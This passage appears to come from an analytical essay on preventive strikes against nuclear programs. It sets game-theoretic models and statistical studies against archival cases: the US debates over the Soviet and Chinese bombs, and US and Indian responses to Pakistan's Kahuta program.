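As an exception, making the second stage much easier can lead the rival to wait longer if the first stage is hard and the two stages start out about equally difficult. The absence of a bomb then becomes stronger evidence that the program is still in the first stage.

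Better intelligence helps the rival catch programs in the second stage, but it also reveals when a program is still in the first stage, which reassures the rival and gives the proliferator more time. Which effect is larger depends on how patient the rival is. If an impatient rival attacks after a single silent period, raising its chance of learning the stage from 20% to 80% per period increases the proliferator's chance of getting the bomb from 7% to 17%, because the rival calls off many attacks it would otherwise have launched. If the rival never attacks on suspicion, the same improvement cuts the proliferator's chance from 68% to 35% and raises the chance of war from 32% to 65%.

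In this model, better intelligence makes mistaken wars less likely but often makes war overall more likely. Surprisingly, it can also help the proliferator, but only if the rival starts with poor intelligence and is quick to attack. A state with good satellites and years of patience is unlikely to fit that description.

### When thin evidence is enough

In Debs and Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* model, the fear of detection can stop a state from starting a program, which it cannot do in Bas and Coe's no-deal case. The proliferator decides whether to make a military investment that will strengthen it in the next period. The rival may detect the investment. It never receives a false alarm, so a detection is conclusive, but if it detects nothing, there may be no program or the proliferator may have hidden one. The rival then makes an offer or attacks.

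Peace holds if the investment costs more than it is worth. It also holds if a preventive war would cost the rival more than the bomb would, because the rival then does not attack even when it is certain about the program. Finally, peace holds if detection is likely enough to deter the proliferator. This happens when the investment's value multiplied by the chance of escaping detection is no greater than its cost.

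If none of these conditions is met, both sides have to be unpredictable. The rival would always attack a proliferator that was certain to invest, so the investment would be wasted. But if the proliferator were certain not to invest, the rival would never attack without proof, and the proliferator could then gain by investing in secret. So the proliferator invests with some probability, and the rival attacks with some probability. Suppose the bomb would benefit the proliferator by 40 and harm the rival by 40, the program costs 10, a preventive war costs 20, and the rival detects half of all programs. The proliferator then invests two-thirds of the time. The rival attacks whenever it detects a program, and half the time when it doesn't detect one. War follows in two-thirds of cases, and in a quarter of these wars the rival attacks a state that had no program.

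The model also shows why a rival needs less evidence to attack a weak state. Without proof, the rival in effect applies the attack rule to a strike that is certain to work. In this example, it must think a program is at least 50% likely (20 ÷ 40) before it attacks. If the target is weaker, so that the rival would lose only 8 by attacking, 20% is enough (8 ÷ 40).

A weaker state knows this and takes fewer risks. With a war cost of 8, it invests only one time in three, and the chance of war falls from 67% to 58%. But the share of wars that are mistaken rises from 25% to 57%. A weak state that has no program can't easily prove it, and its rival needs little suspicion to attack. The United States, for example, invaded Iraq in 2003 and found no active nuclear program.

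Better intelligence helps more clearly in this model. If the rival detected three-quarters of programs instead of half, the proliferator in the first example would stop investing and war would be avoided. Bas and Coe reach a different result because their proliferator never stops. The two models thus differ on whether the fear of attack can make a state give up, which is also what scholars dispute about Debs and Monteiro's wider theory.

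Debs and Monteiro also consider strikes that only delay a program. If both sides are patient and a strike keeps the proliferator from arming for N periods, the rival can in effect spread its losses from the war over N + 1 periods. If the rival would lose 20 in a war that delays the bomb by four periods, the war is worth fighting when a nuclear-armed proliferator would make the rival lose more than 4 per period. If the delay is only one period, that loss has to exceed 10. Even between patient states, a deal in which the rival offers concessions can fail, because the concessions make an attack more attractive. A successful strike stops the program for a time without the rival having to concede anything.

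### What the record of attacks shows

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) published the first statistical study of these decisions, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*. They collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as seriously considered if, for example, a leader authorized a strike that never took place, a cabinet-level official argued for one in private, or one government asked another to help. They then tested which conditions made such cases more likely, but did not look at how close each program was to success.

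A later survey, Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941, well above the three in Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief, mainly because it includes strikes during wider wars. Iran damaged Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1980, Iraq repeatedly bombed the unfinished Iranian power plant at Bushehr from 1984, and the United States bombed Iraqi facilities in 1991. The survey also describes plans that were never carried out, including Egypt's against Israel in 1967 and Pakistan's against India in 1984. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack South Africa's Y Plant, and Washington did not respond positively. Moscow therefore wanted to stop the South African bomb more than its inaction suggests, though apparently not enough to attack alone.

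Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state was more likely to attack a proliferator, or seriously consider it, when the two had already fought each other, when the proliferator was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy interests diverged. Fuhrmann uses Algeria to show why past conflict matters. Algeria may have wanted the bomb and was slow to consider normal relations with Israel, but Israel did not attack Algeria's reactors, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. He also notes that every attack on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, even though several democracies built the bomb or considered it.

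Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter attackers, and worries about international condemnation did not seem to affect their willingness to strike. Both findings count against the theory that proliferators are protected when an attack would have serious consequences for the attacker.

In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* with the original data and code. They obtained the published estimate for past violent conflict, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, according to FORRT's online atlas of replications. This gives a 95% range of roughly 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure but its size is not. The atlas labels the result "computationally reproducible, not checked". Rerunning the code confirms the calculation, but it can't test whether the original researchers classified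 the cases well or whether other reasonable choices would have given the same answer.

Bas and Coe think earlier studies missed the importance of timing. They tested 22 episodes using a revised version of the Fuhrmann and Kreps data and a collection of American intelligence estimates. They counted a program as nearing success when the low estimate of the time to a bomb was four years or less. According to Chicago Policy Review, the likelihood of a preventive attack was about 6% when a program was nearing success and 1.9% when it was further away. Serious consideration of an attack was more than fourteen times as likely when a program was nearing success.

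These figures support the idea that rivals watch and wait, but they depend on many judgments. Bas and Coe had estimates only from the United States and used them for other potential attackers too. They added the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the 2007 Israeli raid on Syria, but left out the American and British strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 because they considered them punishment rather than prevention. Without declassified records, they also had to assume that the United States seriously considered attacking Libya in 2003, and that it or Israel considered attacking Iran in 2003 and 2005. They report that dropping these last assumptions does not substantively change the results. Causation may also run partly in reverse, because a government already considering an attack will look harder at the program.

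The evidence on serious consideration of an attack is more persuasive than the evidence on attacks themselves. Bas and Coe themselves class the Iraqi program before 1981 and the Syrian program before 2007 as in the first stage and not nearing success. Yet Israel attacked both, in the clearest peacetime strikes in the record up to that point. In the model, these would count as mistaken wars, but a simpler explanation is that each program depended on one reactor, which Israel could destroy before it started operating. The model leaves out this reason to strike early because it assumes that an attack works equally well at any time before the bomb is ready.

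Some skeptics argue that the few strikes on nuclear facilities would have happened even without a nuclear program. This is at least partly true of most of the wartime raids. Iraq bombed Bushehr as part of a campaign against economic and industrial targets, and the United States would have fought Iraq in 1991 over Kuwait in any case. The argument fails for the Israeli raids of 1981 and 2007, whose only targets were the reactors. But the skeptics do point to a problem with the statistics. A state already at war has less to fear from retaliation because its enemy is already fighting back, so including wartime strikes understates how much retaliation deters strikes in peacetime.

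### The states missing from the record

These results probably don't contradict the theory that high costs protect proliferators, because a data set of nuclear programs leaves out states that wanted a bomb but never started a program because they expected an attack.

In a hypothetical group of 200 states that want the bomb, 100 would be easy to attack and 100 would be hard to attack. Of the easy targets, 90 foresee an attack and do nothing. The other ten start programs because their rivals are unusually reluctant to use force, but one is attacked anyway. All 100 hard targets start programs, and ten are attacked by rivals frightened enough to do it despite the difficulty. A researcher who looked only at actual programs would find a 10% attack rate in both groups and conclude that the difficulty of attacking makes no difference. That would be wrong, because the data would leave out the 90 states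 that never started programs because they would have been easy to attack.

Proliferators that can do more damage in retaliation, such as those with large armies, also tend to seem more dangerous once they have a bomb. Under the attack rule, a high C prevents an attack only if it exceeds p × s × L, and L may be high for the same states. A statistical comparison has to separate the effects of C and L, which is difficult with so few attacks. Failing to find a deterrent effect in such a small sample is weak evidence that there is none.

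Another difficulty is that when a government plans a strike but drops it for fear of the consequences, the data count the case as serious consideration, although deterrence succeeded. Fuhrmann accepts in his later survey that the United States refrained from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences. He also reports that India decided against attacking Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta partly because its officials feared international condemnation.

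However, missing states could explain away almost any result against the theory, so their possible existence does not support it. Better evidence comes from governments that faced the same program and chose differently. In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the Syrian reactor. Bush thought the mission was militarily straightforward but refused because he expected "severe blowback" from an unannounced attack on a sovereign country. Israel, which had more to fear from a Syrian bomb, destroyed the reactor itself that September.

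## The Soviet Union and China: American strikes considered and rejected, 1945 to 1964

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and its officials knew this would not last. According to a 1946 paper in the State Department's published records, American preeminence "will wane with the passage of time". The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, and China tested one on October 16, 1964. In both cases some senior Americans had wanted to use force. The archives show what the others feared at the time, so this evidence depends less than usual on hindsight.

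### Who wanted to attack the Soviet Union

As the war in Europe ended, Winston Churchill asked his planners to study a surprise attack on Soviet forces, to begin on July 1, 1945, but they thought it infeasible. *Historical Trends on Preemption* names Churchill and the philosopher Bertrand Russell among those who later explained the logic of a preventive war while the American nuclear monopoly lasted.

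Many of the American advocates were military officers. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes a classified memo in which Admiral Ralph Ofstie advocated a preventive war fought largely with atomic bombs. General Orvil Anderson of the Air Force argued that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force meant to destroy America, so destroying that force first counts as defense. In December 1947, a board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the United States be ready to strike before an enemy could do it serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff bracketed the relevant paragraphs of the board's report, sent it to President Truman, and told him that such a change of policy was a political decision for him to make.

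Gentile calls all of this preventive war, but some of it was closer to pre-emption. The Bikini board wanted to forestall a surprise attack, and Ofstie hinted at a surprise biological attack if there was evidence that the Soviet Union intended one. Anderson's argument was fully preventive, because it required only that the enemy was arming.

The loudest public calls for preventive war came after the Soviet test. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said the country should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterward Anderson told a newspaper that he could break up five Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered. The Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post, and Time's *Background For War* reported that Truman had "effectively, and prudently, muffled" official talk of preventive war.

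Truman wrote in his memoirs that "[y]ou don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace". Gentile cautions that Truman was reading the later doctrine of deterrence back into the 1940s, when planners thought mainly about how to win a war. The memoirs are therefore weak evidence of what Truman would have done if an attack had looked easy. The war plans are better evidence, and they show that an attack looked difficult.

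### What bombing could have achieved

The United States had few atomic weapons during its monopoly. According to declassified figures, the stockpile held nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949. In 1948 a team needed about two days to assemble each bomb, and only about thirty bombers could carry one. The rest of the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947.

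Early American studies concluded that the Soviet army could easily overrun much of Western Europe. In Pincher, the first war plan against the Soviet Union, planners assumed that American forces would withdraw from the continent while bombers attacked from Britain, Egypt and India. By 1948 they hoped to make a fighting retreat to the Rhine and hold the Soviet army there. They planned to bomb oil, transport, tank factories and other industries, much as they had against Germany, and expected the damage to weaken the Soviet Union over time.

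The Harmon Report, written by a military committee in 1949, estimated that the Soviet Union would lose 30% to 40% of its industry if atomic bombs struck seventy of its cities. The committee doubted that the bombing would break the population's will and thought it might unite people behind their government. It also concluded that Soviet forces could still advance quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East. A preventive war would therefore have exposed America's allies to the invasion that the United States most wanted to avoid. In the attack rule from the first section, C was very large, yet the attack was not expected to end the Soviet state.

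A smaller strike on the nuclear program alone was hardly possible, because the United States knew little about the Soviet plants. It had no spy satellites or high-altitude U-2 aircraft in the 1940s. American intelligence also badly misjudged when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. An estimate of July 1949 gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union tested a bomb less than two months later, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) repeated those dates on September 20, three weeks after the test.

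This was a clear case of what Bas and Coe call surprise acquisition. The US government expected to have four more years, so it had little reason to decide in 1949 whether to attack. But a correct forecast would probably not have led to an attack, because it would not have given the United States more bombs or an army able to hold Europe.

### Why the Soviet Union did not wait

If the United States could not credibly attack, the Soviet Union might have delayed an expensive program and asked for concessions in return. Spaniel (2019), in *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War*, offers a reason it built the bomb at once instead. His model depends on how the threat of preventive war changes over time.

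In each period of the model, the rival offers a division of something both sides want. The proliferator can accept the offer, go to war or pay to build weapons. If it starts building, the rival sees this and can attack before the weapons are ready.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stake is worth 100 a year. A proliferator with no hope of a bomb has to settle for 30. With a bomb it would get 60, and it gives up the equivalent of 10 a year to run the program. A war would leave the rival with 70 a year, minus whatever it loses by fighting.

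If war always costs the rival 35 a year, the rival never attacks, because war would leave it with 35, while it would keep 40 even if the proliferator got the bomb. The two can still make a deal in which the rival offers the proliferator slightly more than 50. The proliferator accepts because building a bomb would leave it with only 50 after expenses, and the rival keeps almost 50 instead of 40. The deal lasts because the proliferator can still build a bomb if the payments stop.

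Now suppose that the rival is exhausted from a recent war and will recover in three years, after which it would lose only 15 by fighting a new one. An attack would then leave it with 55, so it would attack any program that the proliferator started. The proliferator could no longer threaten to build, and the rival would have no reason to offer more than 30. Any promise the rival makes today to keep offering more is therefore not believable.

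Even if the proliferator received the whole stake of 100 a year for three years and 30 a year after that, it would collect only 810 over twenty years (3 × 100 + 17 × 30). Building now brings 1,000 (20 × 50), so it builds while it is safe to do so, although both sides would have preferred a deal that lasted.

In Spaniel's model, the rival cannot keep its promise of concessions because it will later be able to take them back, whereas in Powell's account of preventive war the rising state is the one that cannot keep its promise. If the rival could already fight a war easily, the proliferator would not build. The model predicts that a state will build a bomb when its rival is weak now and both sides expect the rival to become stronger. Any expected improvement in a rival's ability to strike, including one from a growing lead in AI, would create the same incentive to build.

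The "cost" of war in the model includes a country's reluctance to fight as well as its physical losses. Spaniel applies this to the years after 1945, when Americans had just fought a world war and wanted their soldiers home. In his reading, Soviet leaders expected American pressure to grow as this war-weariness faded, so they had good reason to finish the bomb before that happened.

The timing fits, but recovery from war exhaustion is only one possible reason an attack would have become more credible. The American stockpile grew almost twentyfold between 1946 and 1949, and that alone would have made waiting riskier for the Soviet Union. It is also hard to establish that Stalin would have accepted a deal he could trust, as the model requires. In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under international control and to give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The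 Soviet Union refused. Stalin may have doubted that the Americans would keep their promise, as the model suggests, or he may have wanted a bomb whatever they offered.

### Kennedy's search for a way to stop China

In the early 1960s the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and could photograph China's nuclear plants from the air. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) is the main archival history of its decision on whether to attack them. Mao Zedong had authorized a full-scale nuclear weapons program in January 1955, during a crisis with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. The Soviet Union helped at first, but the aid agreement began to collapse in June 1959, before China received the sample bomb Moscow had promised.

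President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s, according to one of his advisers. In January 1963 his national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that Kennedy wanted to be ready to act unless China agreed to stop. William Foster, who ran the government's arms control agency, recalled Kennedy wondering aloud about sending "kind of an anonymous airplane" to destroy China's nuclear plants. The documents record a good deal of planning, though Bundy later dismissed these discussions as just talk.

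Some early ideas did not involve force. In September 1961 George McGhee, the State Department's head of policy planning, proposed helping India to test a bomb before China did. Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused because he thought spreading nuclear weapons would lead down "a jungle path from which I see no exit". He did approve a propaganda campaign suggesting that China was behind schedule, so that when China tested a bomb, people would ask why it had taken so long.

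In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways to make China sign a treaty banning nuclear tests. The options included diplomatic pressure, sabotage, a blockade, an invasion by Chinese Nationalist forces from Taiwan, conventional bombing and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. Even General Curtis LeMay, who had directed the firebombing of Japan, called it "unrealistic to use overt military force" in his covering memo. He wrote that China might sign the treaty under attack and then break it, and that if the United States acted alone, it had to expect retaliation and a wider war.

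The planning continued anyway. At the end of July the Pentagon asked the Chiefs for a plan to delay the Chinese program as much as possible with conventional bombs. The Chiefs finished the plan in December. It needed so many flights that they suggested looking into a nuclear attack on the same plants.

Another possibility was a commando raid from Taiwan. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler Chiang Kai-shek, came to Washington in September 1963 and asked for transport and technical help. Kennedy questioned whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou, a nuclear site deep inside China, without the Chinese shooting down their planes. He did not want to repeat the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. The two governments still agreed to set up a group to study such raids. The group's records are not available, but the CIA was still considering covert attacks in early 1964.

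### The approach to Moscow

Kennedy hoped that the Soviet Union, which was quarreling openly with China, would help stop the program or at least accept an American attack. The Joint Chiefs doubted that Moscow would agree, but they thought its cooperation could be "the difference between escalation and quick acquiescence" if American aircraft bombed the Chinese plants.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had shown no interest when Kennedy raised the problem at their Vienna summit in June 1961. In May 1963 Bundy invited the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to discuss China privately. Dobrynin complained instead about an American plan for a nuclear missile force within NATO, which would have given West Germany a part in decisions about nuclear weapons. Kennedy considered giving up the plan in return for Soviet help, but Rusk objected because the allies were too deeply involved.

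In July 1963 Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate the test ban, with instructions to ask whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese nuclear program or let the United States do it. Khrushchev would not discuss it. He told Harriman that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained, since "[w]henever someone lacked [nuclear] means he was the one who shouted the loudest". Burr and Richelson think that he may have wanted to repair relations with China, and that he could hardly plan an attack on another communist state while some of his own colleagues regretted the quarrel.

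### A modest threat and a short delay

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist in the State Department, made the first detailed case against an attack. In a study of October 1963, he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia for the foreseeable future. American weapons could reach China but Chinese weapons could not reach the United States, so he thought China's leaders would probably use nuclear weapons only if the mainland came under serious attack. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his forecast that America's military problems would remain "much like those we face now", such as border wars and revolutions with Chinese support. He expected a bomb to give China more political influence over its neighbors, but thought American reassurance could largely offset this.

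Rusk was impressed. Robert Komer of the White House staff told Bundy that there was less reason to attack China if it was going to stay cautious.

In April 1964 Robert Johnson completed a second study, on how an attack might work. American bombers would need too many flights to destroy the plants completely. Taiwan's air force was too weak, and the United States could not convincingly hide its help. The United States had no agents in China who could carry out sabotage. A team of 100 men dropped from Taiwan might do great damage at one site but would not destroy a plant completely, and nearly simultaneous raids on several sites would be hard to manage.

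He thought a successful attack would remove India's most immediate reason to build a bomb and might keep Japan from building one. But it would "buy some time", perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground behind stronger air defenses. By the first section's estimate, a delay that long would spare the attacker only a fifth to a quarter of its loss. He also warned that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, that intelligence might have missed some of the plants, and that much of the world would condemn an unprovoked attack.

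Bundy thought a summary of this work "defused the issue too much". George Rathjens, an arms control official, later made a stronger objection. He argued that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than a similar loss would hurt China, so the imbalance in weapons was less reassuring than it seemed. That danger was still years away in 1964, when China had no missile that could reach the United States. Rathjens also thought Robert Johnson had given too little weight to how an attack would affect other countries' nuclear plans. This point has some force, because India did build a bomb.

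Robert Johnson was right to distrust the intelligence. American analysts assumed China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook the uranium processing plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. They thought the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was far from ready, partly because the building seemed to have room for only 1,800 of the roughly 4,000 compressor stages needed for weapons-grade uranium, but it produced its first satisfactory material in January 1964. A raid on Baotou alone might have slowed later production, but it would have left Lanzhou free to supply the uranium for the first bomb.

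Forecasts of when China would test were also unreliable. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) includes an Air Force memo suggesting that China might test in late 1961, three years before it did. In August 1964 satellite photographs showed a test tower at Lop Nur in western China, and analysts judged that the site could be ready in two months. They still predicted no test before the end of the year, because they did not think China had enough plutonium. Chinese workers had assembled the first test device one week before that estimate.

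### The decision of September 1964

On September 15, 1964, Bundy, Rusk, the secretary of defense and the director of the CIA agreed that it was better to let China test than to launch an "unprovoked unilateral" attack. They would consider striking the plants only if the United States and China were already fighting. They also wanted to ask the Soviet Union again about joint action, including a possible preventive attack. President Lyndon Johnson, who took office after Kennedy's assassination in November 1963, approved their position the same day.

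By then China already had the material for its first test, so an attack on the factories would have come too late to prevent it. The record contains no evidence that the president's advisers knew this. A successful attack could still have limited the number of later bombs.

Bundy met Dobrynin again on September 25. The ambassador blamed the split with China on Mao's "personal megalomania", but he assumed China would get the bomb and said it had no importance for the Soviet Union or the United States. China exploded its device three weeks later. The debris surprised American officials because it contained enriched uranium instead of plutonium.

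The presidential election probably made restraint more attractive to President Johnson, who was running as the candidate of peace against Barry Goldwater and faced the vote in only weeks. But he did not change course after winning. Chiang Kai-shek demanded attacks on the Chinese plants before China could deliver its weapons, and Johnson refused. As the war in Vietnam grew in 1965, he avoided steps that might bring China into it.

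### Did the Soviet alliance still protect China?

The Sino-Soviet defense treaty of 1950 was still in force in 1964. Debs and Monteiro discuss China among the states with loose allies, which suggests that some Soviet protection remained. American officials worried about Moscow. Bundy warned Chiang Ching-kuo against operations that might bring the Soviet Union and China back together, and Robert Johnson feared that either government could mistake a limited raid for the start of a larger war.

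But the treaty does not seem to have been the main obstacle. The drawbacks that Robert Johnson listed in 1964 were poor intelligence, the short delay a strike would cause, Chinese retaliation and political damage. His case did not depend on a Soviet promise to defend China. On the day President Johnson approved the decision, Khrushchev publicly threatened to use modern "weapons of annihilation" to defend the Soviet border against Chinese claims, which suggests that China could not rely on Soviet protection.

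Moscow may have had no intention of fighting for China, but its refusal to cooperate still gave China some protection, because Soviet consent might have made an attack less dangerous. Dobrynin's answer effectively ruled out a joint attack. Burr and Richelson say it effectively settled the argument over direct action, but the president had rejected an unprovoked American attack ten days earlier.

China's size and army explain the American decision not to strike better than its Soviet treaty does. Its nuclear plants were so far inland that spy planes had trouble reaching them and bombers would have needed many flights. Its forces had fought the United States to a stalemate in Korea a decade earlier, and even without the treaty they could have threatened Taiwan or entered the war in Vietnam.

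The modest estimate of the threat made the Chinese bomb easier to accept, but it doesn't fully explain why the United States did not attack. Kennedy apparently never saw Robert Johnson's work, and he still did not order an attack in 1963. Bundy still thought the estimate was too mild, yet he joined the recommendation against acting alone. In November 1964 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara called China's nuclear capability a greater long-term threat than North Vietnam. He thought the plants worth bombing if the United States began heavy bombing of North Vietnam, when the risk of war with China would already be high. These men disagreed about how much harm a Chinese bomb would do, but none is on record as ready for the United States to start a war with China alone to prevent it. Kennedy might have become ready had he lived, but the documents cannot settle that question.

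The forecast that China would be cautious proved more accurate than Kennedy's fears. Burr and Richelson go further, saying that an attack would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good. They are probably right, although nobody can know how much a Chinese defeat would have discouraged India or Pakistan. The most serious later threat to China's nuclear facilities came from the Soviet Union, still formally its ally, which threatened to attack them in August 1969 while Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border. By then China had nuclear weapons.

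## Pakistan: a program shielded by a protector that opposed it, 1979 to 1990

Pakistan was smaller than China and closer to its enemies. Its enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad, was about thirty minutes by air from India, which had defeated Pakistan in 1971 and tested a nuclear device in 1974. The United States also wanted the Pakistani program stopped. Yet for most of the 1980s it armed and financed the government that ran the program, and nobody attacked Kahuta.

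### From sanctions to aid

Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, secretly decided to seek the bomb after the country's defeat in 1971. American analysts assumed he would use plutonium, as they had once assumed about China, and concentrated on a French contract to build Pakistan a separation plant. Meanwhile the metallurgist A. Q. Khan had stolen centrifuge designs in the Netherlands and was buying parts abroad for an enrichment plant. In April 1978 the CIA judged that even a crude Pakistani device was probably many years away. The enrichment program came to light that year after British customs officials noticed suspicious purchases, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010).

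The American ambassador, Arthur Hummel, later said that in January 1979 he confronted General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto, with satellite photographs of Kahuta. Zia called the charge "absolutely ridiculous" and offered to let American experts visit any site in the country, but his Foreign Ministry refused to let them in. American intelligence expected Pakistan to have enough enriched uranium for a test by 1983 or, more likely, 1984.

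Some State Department officials wanted to offer Pakistan $290 million in military and economic aid to ease its fear of India. Their colleagues rejected the idea, partly because Congress would not pay a country that was plainly building a bomb. Instead, the Carter administration suspended aid in April 1979 under the Symington amendment, which barred aid to countries that imported enrichment technology without international safeguards.

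Pakistan kept building. By June the State Department thought its own efforts had "reached a dead end", according to documents in the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. By September officials were working toward an understanding that Pakistan would neither test a bomb nor pass its technology to others. The United States had begun to lower its demands before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December.

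After the invasion, the United States needed Pakistan as a route for aid to the Afghan resistance. In January 1980 Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that Washington would set the nuclear issue aside for the time being. Carter offered $400 million in aid, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts". The Reagan administration then arranged a package worth several billion dollars and agreed to sell Pakistan F-16 fighters. Congress waived the Symington amendment for five years, on condition that aid would stop if Pakistan tested a weapon.

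### What Washington knew and what it certified

By mid-1981 State Department analysts thought Pakistan could probably build a working device once it had the fissile material. The next spring American officials found that Pakistani agents were trying to buy metal hemispheres for a bomb. In July 1982 President Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Zia. Zia denied everything. Walters thought Zia either did not know what his agents were doing or was a "superb and patriotic liar". In November Secretary of State George Shultz told Reagan there was "overwhelming evidence" that Zia was breaking his assurances.

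Reagan responded by setting limits. In December 1982 he told Zia not to assemble or test a device, transfer the technology, violate international safeguards or separate plutonium outside them. In a September 1984 letter he added a 5% ceiling on uranium enrichment. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the government's arms control agency, wanted to threaten to end aid, but the letter made no explicit threat (Burr 2015, *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*). Zia replied that Pakistan would do nothing to embarrass the administration, but did not mention the 5% ceiling. In March 1985 the administration notified Congress that it would supply Pakistan with 500 Sidewinder missiles.

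By June 1986 Adelman wrote that Pakistan had broken the ceiling and was enriching uranium highly enough for one or more bombs. In August 1987 a senior American diplomat, Michael Armacost, told Zia that Kahuta had enriched uranium above 90%, according to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013). Zia laughed off the charge.

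By then aid depended on the Pressler amendment of 1985. Senator John Glenn and others had wanted the president to certify that Pakistan neither possessed nor was developing a nuclear weapon, but Congress passed a weaker version. In *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*, President Bush (1989) certified only that Pakistan did "not possess a nuclear explosive device" and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk that it would. On a strict reading, Pakistan could pass this test while holding weapons-grade uranium and every other component, provided it left them unassembled. The Los Angeles Times (1992) describes the test too broadly, as a certification that Pakistan was not producing nuclear weapons.

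Reagan certified Pakistan in 1986 and again on December 17, 1987. The same day, a jury convicted Arshad Pervez over an attempt to buy special steel and beryllium in the United States for the Pakistani program. Another law, the Solarz amendment, called for cutting off aid in such cases. Reagan invoked it in January 1988 and then waived it.

According to Debs and Monteiro's theory, an ally's threats should work on a weak client, as they did on Taiwan. Pakistan was weak, but the United States could not abandon it without endangering the war effort in Afghanistan. A 1985 CIA study predicted that if aid stopped, Zia would reduce his support for the Afghan resistance and speed up the nuclear program. Adelman thought Zia valued American weapons enough to give way if the United States threatened to withhold them. The administration never seriously tried this, so he may have been right.

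Officials also hoped that conventional weapons would make a bomb unnecessary. Bhutto had encouraged this idea in 1974, saying in a statement quoted at the front of Debs and Monteiro's book that Pakistan would not risk its economy on a nuclear program if its conventional arms were sufficient. But selling Pakistan aircraft did not commit the United States to fight India. In March 1979 Hummel had concluded that only security guarantees against India might persuade Pakistan to stop, and the United States never gave them.

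Scholars disagree about how hard Washington tried to stop Pakistan's program. Rabinowitz and Miller (2015), in *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement*, argue that the United States tried to stop it and, when that failed, tried to prevent testing and further steps toward a usable weapon. A review of Or Rabinowitz's book *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests* describes an informal deal in which Washington turned a "blind eye" as long as Pakistan did not test. These accounts are compatible if the deal came after the failed attempt, as the documents from 1979 suggest.

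The American ban on testing did little to hinder Pakistan's program. According to handwritten comments on a State Department paper of 1985, American weapons experts believed that Pakistan could have high confidence in its design without a nuclear test. The ban may even have made Pakistan safer, by discouraging the step most likely to provoke an attack. In June 1979 India's prime minister, Morarji Desai, had told the American ambassador that if Pakistan tested a bomb or was ready to test one, he would act at once "to smash it".

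### Did India plan to bomb Kahuta?

The best evidence comes from declassified American documents, but they record what Americans thought India might do, and their assessments differ. In June 1981 State Department analysts thought India was unlikely to risk an attack. In a September estimate, the CIA expected Prime Minister Indira Gandhi to wait and see, but reported that some Indian defense officials were wondering whether to strike before Pakistan received its F-16s, the type of aircraft Israel had just used to destroy Iraq's Osirak reactor.

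The Express Tribune's *Indira Gandhi considered military strike on Pakistan's nuclear sites* (2015) makes the Indian threat sound more definite. The CIA paper it cites is probably the same estimate or a draft of it, since both are from the same month and have almost the same title. The passage it quotes begins "In the extreme case", so it only weakly supports the headline.

American concern rose again in 1984. In February, State Department analysts thought an Indian strike unlikely, but in a July warning report the CIA called one "a near-term possibility". The CIA may have overstated the danger, since warning reports are meant to flag threats. But American officials went further in talking points prepared for the delivery of Reagan's September letter, writing that India was likely to attack at some point. In these papers, officials called such a strike pre-emptive, though it would have been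 preventive in the sense used here.

Another CIA assessment, which Swarajya (2017) dates to about November 1984, concluded that India could carry out an air strike on Pakistan's nuclear plants. According to India TV, the assessment described India's air force as larger and better than Pakistan's but said that success would depend on surprise and speed. These findings are not evidence that India planned a strike.

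Evidence of actual Indian planning is thinner. Brookings' *In 1981 Indian Air Force conducted feasibility study on attacking Kahuta* cites the scholar W. P. S. Sidhu for the claim in its title. The claim is plausible, but air forces study many attacks that governments never intend to order. Some Indian analysts also describe an operation that India called off in 1982. Asianet Newsable notes that the CIA files do not show whether this operation had full political approval or how close India came to launching it.

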